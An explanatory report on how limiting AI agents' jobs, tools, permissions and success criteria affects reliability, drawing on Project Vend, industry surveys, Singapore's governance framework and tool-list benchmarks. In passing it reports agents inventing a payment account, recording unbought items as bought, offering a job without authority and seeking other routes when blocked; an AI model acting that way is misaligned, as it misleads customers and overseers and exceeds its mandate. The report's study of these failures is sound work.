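# Restricting AI agents by job scope, tool list and success criteria: effects on reliability and costs to capability

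## What can be restricted in an AI agent, and how reliability is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, search the web and operate other software. A chatbot can give a wrong answer, but an agent can also delete a file or pay the wrong person, so the people who deploy agents usually restrict which jobs they take, which tools they see, what the surrounding system lets them do, and what counts as finished work.

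The usual advice is to restrict agents early. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to limit an agent's tools and its access to other systems while they are still planning it. This advice is mainly about containing harm, and it is less clear whether restriction also makes an agent better at its job. A refund agent with five tools may choose well among them, but it may lack a sixth that a customer's problem requires.

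### The agent loop

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $54 water bottle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. The shop's agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program called the harness. The harness first assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the definitions of the available tools, and the customer's message. The model then produces either a message to the customer or a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the values to put into it. Here it calls the order-lookup tool with her order number.

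The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt (one bottle, delivered four days ago, paid by card) and sends the full prompt back to the model. The model then calls the refund tool with the order, the item and the card. The harness runs that call and adds the confirmation to the prompt. On the third pass, the model calls no tool and writes to the customer that her refund is on its way, which ends the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces most current agents to ReAct, a 2023 design that alternates reasoning, action and observation.

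The model produces text and has no direct access to the shop's database. An action requested in that text happens only if the harness executes it, so software can block an action after the model has selected it.

The prompt also keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, and Bolin points out that an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. The harness then replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which can omit details, including instructions.

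### Four things to restrict

**Job scope** is the range of tasks people deploy the agent to do. The shop might have its agent handle refunds on delivered orders and leave disputed charges and lost parcels to an employee. IMDA asks companies to consider how much error a job tolerates, how complex it is, and whether anyone can undo a mistake. For example, an agent can rebook a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it can't take back an email it sent to an outside party. IMDA considers an ordinary program with fixed steps better than an agent for some jobs.

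**The tool list** is the set of tools whose descriptions the model receives. A tool is a function the agent can call, and its definition gives its name, what it does and the inputs it takes. Bolin's example list for Codex has tools for running commands, updating a plan and searching the web, plus a weather forecast tool that the user has added. The prompt includes all of these definitions on every pass through the loop.

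Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes as the standard way to connect agents to outside tools, data and applications. A company that offers tools runs an MCP server, which lists the tools and answers calls to them. In the version of the standard released in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each call is a self-contained message with the tool's name and inputs. Adding tools has therefore become easy, and long tool lists are now common enough to need managing. Anthropic warns developers that every connected server adds all of its tool definitions to every request unless the harness loads them on demand.

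**Permissions** are what the surrounding system lets the agent do, regardless of the model's output. For example, the shop's payment system could reject any refund above $100 from the agent's account. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires.

**Success criteria** are the stated conditions by which a person or a program judges finished work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example set for a refund agent. The agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than $100, resolve the support ticket and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. A second language model grades the conversation against a rubric that includes empathy and clear explanation.

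A success criterion restricts an agent only if the agent is told what it is. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. At the end of each conversation, it compares the database with the one correct outcome, which the agent never sees, so the criterion measures the agent's work without guiding it. A programmer who tells a coding agent to make three failing tests pass does give it the criterion, so the agent can run the tests, edit the code and repeat until all three pass.

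Even a precise criterion can miss a failure. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could leave the database in the right state and still break the shop's policy by processing a return the customer never confirmed.

### Seeing a tool and having permission to use it

Removing a tool from an agent's tool list is different from denying permission to use it, though the two often have the same result. Rules in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can do either. Denying `Bash`, the tool for running commands, removes it from the model's context, so the model has no definition of it. Denying `Bash(rm *)`, which covers commands that delete files, leaves the tool in place, but the software blocks a deletion when the model attempts one. The model then receives a rejection message as the result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

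The labels on such settings can be misleading. In Anthropic's developer kit, the list of "allowed" tools contains those that can run without a person's prior approval. Anthropic explains that a tool missing from that list remains available to the model, and that a developer who wants to hide it has to put it on the list of disallowed tools.

Hiding a tool and blocking it fail in different ways. A hidden tool takes up no space in the prompt and can't be chosen by mistake, but hiding it does not stop the agent from doing the same thing with another tool. If the shop removes the refund tool but leaves a general database tool that can write to the payments table, the agent can still issue a refund. Blocking the write protects the table but leaves the tool's definition in the prompt, so the model may attempt a call that is bound to fail.

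An instruction in the prompt, such as "Never refund more than $100", is a weaker restriction than a limit enforced by software outside the model. A model that usually follows the instruction may at some point break it. Anthropic also cautions that when the harness summarises a long conversation, specific instructions from early on may be lost. The enforced limit still applies in both cases.

The airline and shop in Yao and colleagues' test use both enforced limits and written instructions. If an agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the software returns an error. The airline's baggage allowance exists only in the written policy, and the agent itself enters how many bags the customer must pay for. IMDA recommends enforced limits over instructions, especially for riskier actions, and suggests building a required sequence of steps into the workflow instead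 of instructing the agent to follow it. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content, which a model may assess better.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is how difficult a task an agent can complete, and reliability is how consistently it succeeds. An agent that solves a very difficult programming problem once in ten attempts is capable but unreliable, while one that can only reset passwords, and never fails at it, is reliable but not very capable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring the two separately, since a weaker system can be highly reliable on the tasks it can handle.

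Two similar-looking measures express the difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Programmers use it for problems where a test can pick out the one good answer. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for work such as customer service, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

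If an agent succeeds on 80% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.8³, or 51.2%. With ten attempts, pass@k is practically 100% and pass^k is about 11%. The same agent is therefore excellent for a programmer who needs one working solution, but if a shop uses it to refund ten cracked bottles, it will probably get at least one refund wrong.

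The true p is unknown, so testers run each task several times and estimate pass^k from the results. Yao and colleagues take all possible groups of k attempts and calculate the share in which every attempt succeeded. With eight successes in ten attempts, there are 120 possible groups of three, of which 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 46.7%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51.2%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average when attempts are few.

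An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails predictably or erratically. In a shop where four in five requests are refunds and the rest are exchanges, a predictable agent might get every refund right and every exchange wrong, while an erratic agent might have an 80% chance of getting any request right. Both average 80%, but pass^3, the chance of succeeding on all three attempts at a request, averages 80% for the predictable agent and 51.2% for the erratic one. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. The predictable agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0.36.

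This difference matters a lot when restricting an agent. The shop can eliminate the predictable agent's failures by taking exchanges out of its job scope, but no choice of job scope will do the same for the erratic agent, because there is no kind of task it always gets right.

Rabanser and colleagues count more than repeatability as reliability. They also include how well an agent copes with small changes, such as a rephrased request or a renamed field, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. They measure harm by multiplying the probability that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 4% of tasks and every violation has the maximum severity of 1, the expected harm is 0.04 per task. Permissions that limit each violation to a severity of 0.25 would reduce this to 0.01, even if the agent broke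 rules just as often. Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

The longer a job is, the less likely an agent is to finish it without a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of completing 50 steps without a mistake, and about a 22% chance of doing so three times in a row. To raise the 60% to 90%, it would need 99.8% accuracy at each step, or the job would have to be cut to about ten steps.

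This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the whole task fail. Real agents can do better or worse than that. A coding agent that sees a test fail can repair its own mistake, but one error can also cause others. In an example from IMDA, an invented inventory figure leads an agent to order far too much or too little. Albayaydh and colleagues suspect that long tasks fail more often than a constant error rate predicts, because most agents have limited ability to notice an early error and go back. The 60% is best taken as an illustration of how fast small errors add up, not as a forecast for any particular agent.

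### How a restriction could help or hurt

Restrictions are likely to help. An agent can call the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong inputs, and a shorter tool list gives it fewer chances to make either mistake, particularly if the shop has separate but similar tools for refunds, store credit and exchanges. A shorter list also gives the model less text to process and leaves more room for the customer's problem. The distraction cost is the drop in success caused by showing an agent tools it does not need.

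A clear success criterion might help in a different way, because the agent can use it to decide when to stop. Anthropic contrasts well-scoped tasks with open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase", on which an agent can run for a long time. Permissions may be worth having even if they don't improve the success rate, as long as they reduce the damage from each error.

The reasons to expect restrictions to do harm are about as plausible as the reasons to expect them to help. A restricted agent may lack a tool it needs, and the success lost that way is the missing-tool cost. For example, an agent without an exchange tool can give up or refund a customer who wanted a replacement.

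A success criterion may be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen, but the model failed the test. An agent held strictly to that criterion would have served the customer worse.

Rules may also interfere with the task, since they take up space in the same prompt and the agent has to apply them all while it works. An enforced limit may block a valid route. For example, a $100 cap on refunds blocks a justified refund of $104 as well as a fraudulent one. Limits on the number of turns carry the same risk. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent runs the tests, reads the files and then fixes the code, and a cap of two turns would have ended the run before the fix. A blocked agent may also look for another way to reach the goal, which isn't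 necessarily safer.

These are all hypotheses, and several can be true of the same restriction at once. Testing them takes care because narrowing an agent's job can raise its score without improving the agent. Suppose a shop receives 100 requests, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard. Its agent succeeds on 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, so it completes 84 in total. If the shop sends the hard requests to employees, the agent's success rate rises from 84% to 95% and its failures fall from 16 to 4, but it completes only 76 requests, and the shop has to pay people to handle the other 20. This may well be worthwhile for the shop, but the success rate alone doesn't measure the drop in completed requests or the added labor.

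## Narrow jobs and fixed procedures: Anthropic's shop and agents in companies

In 2025 Anthropic had an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent started with a broad job and few rules. Anthropic later gave it more tools, required it to follow a procedure for quoting prices, and assigned part of its work to other agents. The shop went from losing money to mostly making it, but Anthropic also replaced the underlying model, so it is hard to know what the restrictions contributed.

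### A shop with a broad brief

Anthropic began *Project Vend* with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. For about a month, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop with a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. According to its prompt, it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and email Andon Labs for physical help. It talked with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. Anthropic also told it that it could sell more unusual items than snacks and drinks.

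The published part of the prompt limited the size of orders but had no rules about checking costs before quoting a price or about who could get a discount.

Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it ran the shop at a loss. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense and expensive metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many of them to sell for less than it had paid. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

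Claudius did not reliably correct mistakes after people pointed them out. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Confining the shop to food and drinks would have prevented the losses on cubes, but not the discounts or the invented account, and it would have ruled out products that later made money. Anthropic blamed many of the failures on a lack of scaffolding, meaning more careful prompts and better business tools. It also suspected that a model trained to be a helpful assistant was too willing to say yes to customers.

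### More tools, a required check and separate roles

Anthropic described a second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) in December of that year. Several changes expanded what the agent could do, and others restricted it.

| Change | Type | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser for researching prices, deliveries and suppliers | More capability | Helped a lot |
| Inventory records that show what each item cost | More information | Intended to prevent sales at a loss |
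| Payment links | More capability | Let the agent collect money before ordering |
| Check of price and delivery time before answering a product request | Required procedure | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| Manager agent that sets targets and approves financial decisions | Approval step | About 80% fewer discounts, but three times as many refunds |
| Separate agent for custom merchandise | Narrower job for each agent | A success, partly because of the clear division of roles |

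Anthropic counts the required check among the changes with the most impact. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its revised prompt told it to look up both before answering. Anthropic describes this as forcing the agent to follow procedures, but the agent could have ignored the instruction. The check probably also depended on the new tools, since the agent needed a reliable source for prices.

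The manager agent, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash, was less useful. It gave Claudius sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Giveaways fell by half, and Seymour turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also doubled the number of store credits and tripled the number of refunds, which cost the shop more than discounts because they return the full price. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of its manager. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, so requiring one to approve the other's decisions added little independent judgment.

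The merchandise agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom products, which left Claudius with the food and drinks. Each agent's job became narrower, while the shop sold more kinds of things. The refund agent in the earlier example, by contrast, improved its success rate by passing its hard requests to employees. Dividing roles can narrow each agent's job without turning any work away, although somebody has to build and maintain the second agent.

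Weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase, and the business expanded to New York and London. It still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items, and it kept making mistakes that no procedure covered. Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When another report came in, this time of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who made it as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. A rule about checking prices doesn't help in these situations, and writing a rule for each of them in advance would be difficult.

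### How much of the improvement came from the restrictions

The model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then to Sonnet 4.5 during the same period. A better model might have priced cubes sensibly with the old prompt and tools. Anthropic kept adjusting the setup throughout and acknowledges that the phases have no clear boundary, so comparing profits before and after can't isolate the effect of any single change.

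Anthropic's employees also got tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced discounts regardless of the agent's instructions. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, and engraving tungsten cubes in-house made it much easier to make money on them.

The evidence is strongest for the required check, because prices and waiting times moved in the direction one would expect if the agent had started looking them up, but a newer model might have quoted more carefully without being told to. The evidence for separate roles is Anthropic's judgment of why Clothius did well. A proper test would run the new model with the old setup and the old model with the new one, ideally in several shops. Anthropic did let Wall Street Journal reporters try both setups, but it did so to see how they could trick the agent, and its account includes no figures comparing the two.

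Andon Labs has since given agents broader jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the company now has agents running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden, with a lead agent that delegates purchasing, logistics and customer messages to others. Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said he doubted humans could run the vending machine much better. He also said that agents do better in simpler businesses, and that the café and the shop are messier. These are a founder's impressions of his own product, and he gave no accounts to support them.

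In a trial at the magazine Fortune, around 25 editors and reporters asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, including one backed by a forged letter. But with dozens of requests open at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. Limiting the number of requests an agent handles at a time may therefore matter as much as limiting the kinds of requests it takes.

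### How companies limit their agents

Most companies give their agents much less freedom than Claudius had. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main results of their paper, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), cover the 86 survey responses about systems already in production or in a pilot.

Sixty of those respondents reported how long their agent works alone. In 68% of cases it takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Among the 20 teams interviewed, 16 use a workflow whose sequence the developers set in advance. For example, one team's agent prepares requests for insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but it decides how to carry out each stage. Only one team lets its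 agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

The interviewed teams limited the number of steps because agents plan differently from one run to the next, complex problems are harder to get right, and long runs are slow. Short runs also give small errors less time to add up. But step limits require more human attention, since an agent that stops every ten steps would need a person four times before finishing a 50-step job.

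The difficulty of testing is another reason to keep agents simple. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known correct answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of different versions. A coding agent can quickly check its code by running tests, but a mistake by an agent that handles insurance may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money. If a team can't easily tell whether its agent is right, it makes sense to have an expert review the work often.

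Teams also restrict what agents can change. One lets its agent write bug reports for engineers but gives it no way to alter the live system. Just over half of the surveyed systems serve their company's employees, and interviewed teams said they often start with internal users because mistakes do less damage and someone is there to notice them.

Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up capability in exchange for control. Their data show that this trade is common but not how much it improves reliability, because the researchers asked how teams had designed their agents and did not measure how often the agents succeeded. They also selected systems that had reached users. Failed projects may have used fixed workflows and short runs just as often, in which case these features would not explain why the others reached users.

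The respondents probably overrepresent the researchers' own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. The teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have surpassed. Companies may now allow longer runs, but several reasons for keeping runs short, such as slow feedback on mistakes, don't depend on the model.

### Do agents fail when they leave the usual route?

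A fixed workflow makes sense if agents tend to fail when they depart from a sequence of steps that works. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) looked for this pattern in the published records of Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. The tasks average about 20 rounds of tool calls and involve everyday and professional software, such as email, spreadsheets and online shops.

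With three attempts at each task, there were 2,286 complete pairs of a model and a task. In 1,485 of them the model failed every time, and in 286 it succeeded every time. Lee concentrated on the other 515, where the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

For each task, Lee compiled the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. A run's adherence to this usual set is its Jaccard similarity, a standard measure of overlap:

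adherence = (number of tools in both sets) / (number of tools in either set).

One task was to create a milestone on GitHub. The usual set had three tools, which fetch data, write a file and declare the task done. A run that uses exactly these three scores 1. A run that fetches the data, tries one unusual tool and gives up scores 1/4, because the run and the usual set share one tool out of four in total. The order of the calls doesn't affect the score. Lee also tried measures that take order into account and got similar but weaker results, so the main finding applies more to the choice of tools than to fixed sequences.

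Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on adherence, on average, than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The average covers the 488 pairs for which Lee could define a usual set of tools from other model families' successes. Lee estimates that this difference corresponds to a 5.3-percentage-point higher chance of success. Runs that leave the usual tools therefore fail more often, but the link is weak, since the successful run did not have higher adherence in about 40% of the pairs.

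The argument that leaving the usual tools causes failure rests on comparing pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, which differ because a language model generates text with some randomness. Lee did not compare all successful runs with all failed ones because better models might be more likely both to choose the usual tools and to succeed, and so might any model on an easy task. Lee also checked whether run length or obvious tool choices could explain the gap. It shrank to 0.053 after an adjustment for length, and to 0.036 without the tools whose names matched the subject of the task.

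But randomness affects everything a model does, including how it reads a file and what it types into a tool. Suppose an agent misreads a file, gets stuck, and tries unusual tools as a result. Its use of those tools would be a symptom of the failure, and forcing it back to the usual ones might not help. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could cause both low adherence and failure.

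The timing fits either explanation. Lee found no clear gap in the first half of the runs, a gap of 0.015 at the three-quarter point, and one of 0.039 at the end. After a call outside the usual set, the next call was also 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, in which each deviation makes another more likely. But an agent that was already in trouble and trying to recover would leave much the same record.

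Another problem is that the measure penalizes unfinished runs whenever the usual set includes the tools that finish a task. In the GitHub example, a successful run took six steps. A failed run by the same model made the same choices for five steps, then began fetching web pages and made 32 more calls outside the usual set without ever writing the file. Both the unusual calls and the missing final steps lowered its score. An agent that fetched the data and stopped would score 1/3 without using any unusual tools. This penalty may account for some of the gap that appears late.

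Lee proposes a monitor that would check each run when it is three-quarters complete and restart the third of runs that have stuck least closely to the usual tools. Lee estimates, without having run a trial, that this would raise the success rate of these runs from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would stick to the usual tools as closely as successful runs do, and that doing so would make them succeed. A second attempt might help even without better tool choices. Runs in the 515 mixed pairs succeed about 49% of the time on average, so if the restarted runs came from typical pairs, a plain restart could deliver around half of the predicted gain.

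The monitor is only loosely a restriction, since it hides no tools and blocks no actions. But it shares one drawback of restrictions, because nearly 45% of the runs it would discard were going to succeed. Restarting is also easier in a benchmark, where the environment can be reset, than in a business, where the agent may already have refunded a customer. Lee suggests a future experiment with a stricter version, which would put a straying agent back on a sequence of usual tools. That would be much closer to the fixed workflows companies use, and would directly test whether they prevent failures.

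### What Singapore asks of companies

Official guidance recommends many of the limits that companies already use. The first version of IMDA's framework, from January 2026, recommends least privilege for tools and data. A coding assistant, for example, may not need web search if it already has the latest documentation. The framework also recommends standard operating procedures for work that follows a set process, and isolated environments for risky work such as running code.

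IMDA also wants a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data. It accepts that people can't watch everything agents do once a company uses them widely, and it warns that reviewers may come to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. It therefore advises companies to train reviewers and audit their approvals, and also to introduce agents gradually, for instance by starting with experienced users and lower-risk systems. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

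The framework offers little evidence that these limits make agents more reliable. It supports minimum tools with an article by the consultancy PwC, standard procedures with the ride-hailing company Grab's description of its own agent software, and isolation with a McKinsey guide. It cites no experiment that compares agents with and without the limits. The lack of experiments matters less for containing damage, because an agent without write access to a database can't corrupt it. But experiments are needed to find out whether a standard procedure makes an agent's work more consistent, and how many tasks it stops the agent from completing.

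IMDA updated the framework in May 2026. According to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), the new version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It also adds more than ten case studies. Rajah & Tann, a law firm that contributed to the update, includes several of them in its summary, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

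The automation company Dayos, for example, has an agent that handles internal IT requests. It resets passwords by itself, and employees audit the resets every two weeks. For problems with moderate consequences, it proposes a fix and waits for a person's approval. It can't act on requests such as changing someone's permissions. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without external tools. It used that period to set up monitoring, test its safeguards against attacks and fix early technical problems. These cases show that organizations can put the recommendations into practice, but Rajah & Tann's summary includes no success or error rates from before or after the limits.

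## How many tools an agent should see: a test with 1,168 tools

Several experiments test the advice to give agents only the tools they need. Most vary the number of tool descriptions the model receives and measure its success rate. The early experiments mainly studied how unneeded tools distract the model. A 2026 benchmark used the same tasks to measure the harm from distraction and from missing tools, and found that missing tools did more harm.

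### Why developers wanted short lists

In 2025 many developers believed that long tool lists make agents much worse at choosing tools. *RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025), which later papers often cite, gave a model web-search tasks and a choice of MCP servers. When the prompt described every server, the model chose the right one in 13.62% of trials. Gan and Sun then added a retriever, which ranks descriptions by how closely their meaning matches the request, and showed the model only the top result. Accuracy rose to 43.13%.

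This result is now mostly of historical interest. It comes from one model from January 2025, one kind of task and 20 trials per method. The prompt with all the descriptions averaged only 2,134 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is short by current standards. The retriever passed on only one server, so the model had no servers to choose between. The 43.13% therefore mainly measures how often the retriever was right, and the retriever's mistakes probably explain most of the remaining failures.

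In September 2025, Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* introduced the term "tool-space interference" for a broader problem, in which tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective together. For example, an agent might be able to reach GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through a web browser, a command line and an MCP server. It then has to choose among the three at every step. If it switches to another version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old version, and the agent can lose track of which one it is working on.

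Microsoft examined 1,470 MCP servers and found 775 tools with clashing names. The most common clash was "search", which 32 servers used. Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. OpenAI advised developers at the time to aim for fewer than 20 at once. The survey shows that the conditions for interference are common, but Microsoft did not measure how often they cause agents to fail.

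Anthropic's solution was to let the model search for tools when it needs them. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives the example of five MCP servers with 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent has read a request. With tool search, the harness first shows the model only a search tool and perhaps a few tools it uses often. When the model needs another tool, it searches the names and descriptions of the rest, and the harness adds the full definitions of the matches, typically three to five, to the prompt.

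In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised the accuracy of Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and that of the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. It removed about half of Opus 4's failures and about two-fifths of Opus 4.5's, so the two models differ less than their gains of 25 and 8.6 points suggest. Opus 4.5 may have gained fewer points partly because better models are harder to distract, but it also had fewer failures to fix. Anthropic did not publish the tasks or the length of the tool lists.

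Not every test found that long lists hurt. *MCPVerse*, a benchmark from August 2025, reported that a larger set of tools gave one agentic model a tangible benefit. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 with its own version of tool search. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI tested it on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, and tool search used 47% fewer tokens than showing every tool but was no more accurate. Anthropic still warns developers in *Tool search tool* that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

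### How DynamicMCPBench scores an agent

To measure separately how much distraction and missing tools hurt an agent's performance, a tester has to know which tools each task needs. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) got this information for *DynamicMCPBench* from successful agent runs. They gave an agent realistic requests and access to 121 MCP servers, and recorded its tool calls. A second model then turned each successful run into a task by listing the effects that any correct solution must produce and any actions the agent must avoid. The collection has 1,845 tasks.

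In one task, a user asks for a comparison of the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google, including the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings and a year of price history. The agent in the recorded run fetched all of these, plus annual balance sheets and income statements. To pass, another agent has to fetch the same five things, in any order. Two different tools can supply the price history, and the scorer accepts either. The scorer also checks that words such as "earnings" and "balance sheet" appear in the final message, but it does not assess the quality of the comparison.

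This scoring is strict. An agent that fetched only the three things the user listed would fail, because the recorded agent happened to fetch two more. When people reviewed one model's results, they agreed with 95% of the scorer's passes but would have passed half of the runs it failed (230 of 461). Success rates on the benchmark therefore understate what agents can do.

During a test, software answers the agent's calls from the recording instead of sending them to the real servers, so every model gets the same data even if prices or web pages have changed since. But a call with no close match in the recording returns an error, so an agent that finds a new way to do the task will fail it.

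In the main evaluation, Kamiński and colleagues ran 24 models on 750 tasks. Each model's list contained every tool the task needed and some distractors. Even so, the best model solved only 51% of the tasks on all three attempts. The average across models was 39% for tasks that need one or two tools in sequence and 13% for those that need five or more.

### The same tasks with short and long lists

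In a separate test, Kamiński and colleagues selected 150 tasks, with equal numbers of short, medium and long ones, and ran four models on them with different tool lists. The curated list contained the needed tools and a few distractors. The other lists came from a retriever that searched the full catalogue of 1,168 tools. It converted the request and each tool's name and description into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and chose the 4, 8, 16 or 32 tools whose vectors were closest to the request's. One model, MiniMax M3, was also tested with all 1,168 tools in its prompt.

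The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed on a single attempt. The second column gives the percentage of tasks for which the tool list contained everything needed.

| Tools shown | Complete lists | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax M3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, about 8 | 100 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| 4 retrieved | 36.7 | 16.7 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
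| 8 retrieved | 48.0 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 |
| 16 retrieved | 62.7 | 24.0 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 38.0 |
| 32 retrieved | 75.3 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| All 1,168 | 100 | not run | not run | 36.0 | not run |

MiniMax M3 completed 66 of the 150 tasks with the curated list, 54 with all 1,168 tools, and 36 with the eight retrieved tools. The curated and full lists both contain every needed tool, so the 12-task difference between them (8 percentage points) is the loss from distraction. The retrieved list is about as long as the curated one, but for 52% of tasks it lacks something the agent needs. The 30-task difference between these two lists (20 points) is the loss from missing tools.

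So a short list was best when someone who already knew the solution chose it. When a retriever chose the short list, M3 did worse than with the full catalogue. With 32 retrieved tools, it did about as well as with the full catalogue (55 tasks against 54), because fewer distractions made up for the tools that were still missing.

When agents lacked any of the tools a task needed, they succeeded only once in 1,905 attempts. Dividing a model's success rate by the share of lists that were complete therefore gives its approximate success rate on tasks for which it had every needed tool. Kamiński and colleagues don't make this comparison across list lengths, but it can be calculated from their figures. For M3 the result is 49% with 4 tools, 50% with 8 or 16, and 49% with 32. M3's overall success rate rose almost exactly in proportion to the share of complete lists, and the 28 additional tools caused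 no visible distraction.

This calculation has a weakness, because the tasks that a list of four tools can cover tend to be short and easy. Longer lists bring in harder tasks, which should lower the success rate even if the extra tools don't distract the model. The 49% also can't be compared with the 44% for the curated list, which covers all the tasks, including the hardest. For the other three models, the same calculation does show a decline between 4 and 32 tools, from 45% to 38% for Haiku, from 58% to 46% for Kimi and from 62% to 53% for Qwen. Harder tasks or more distraction could explain the decline, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two.

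Stronger models lost more from short lists. With eight retrieved tools, Haiku's success rate fell by 16 percentage points and Qwen's by 23. But relative to each model's success rate with the curated list, the losses were nearly identical, between 42% and 45% for all four models. A missing tool stops strong and weak models alike, so the models that succeeded more often with the curated list lost more successes.

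Anthropic's figures suggest that better models are harder to distract. If so, a short tool list helps each new model less and blocks more tasks, so a list that helped last year's model may limit its replacement.

### Why a retriever misses tools

The retriever in this test looked for tools that resemble the request, but a request usually describes a goal and leaves out the steps. The message about the cracked water bottle, for example, resembles the description of the shop's refund tool but has little in common with that of the order-lookup tool, which the agent has to call first.

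Such dependencies are common. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) counted them in the toolkits of their employer, Arcade, which connects business agents to other software. Of 1,181 tools, 504 need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

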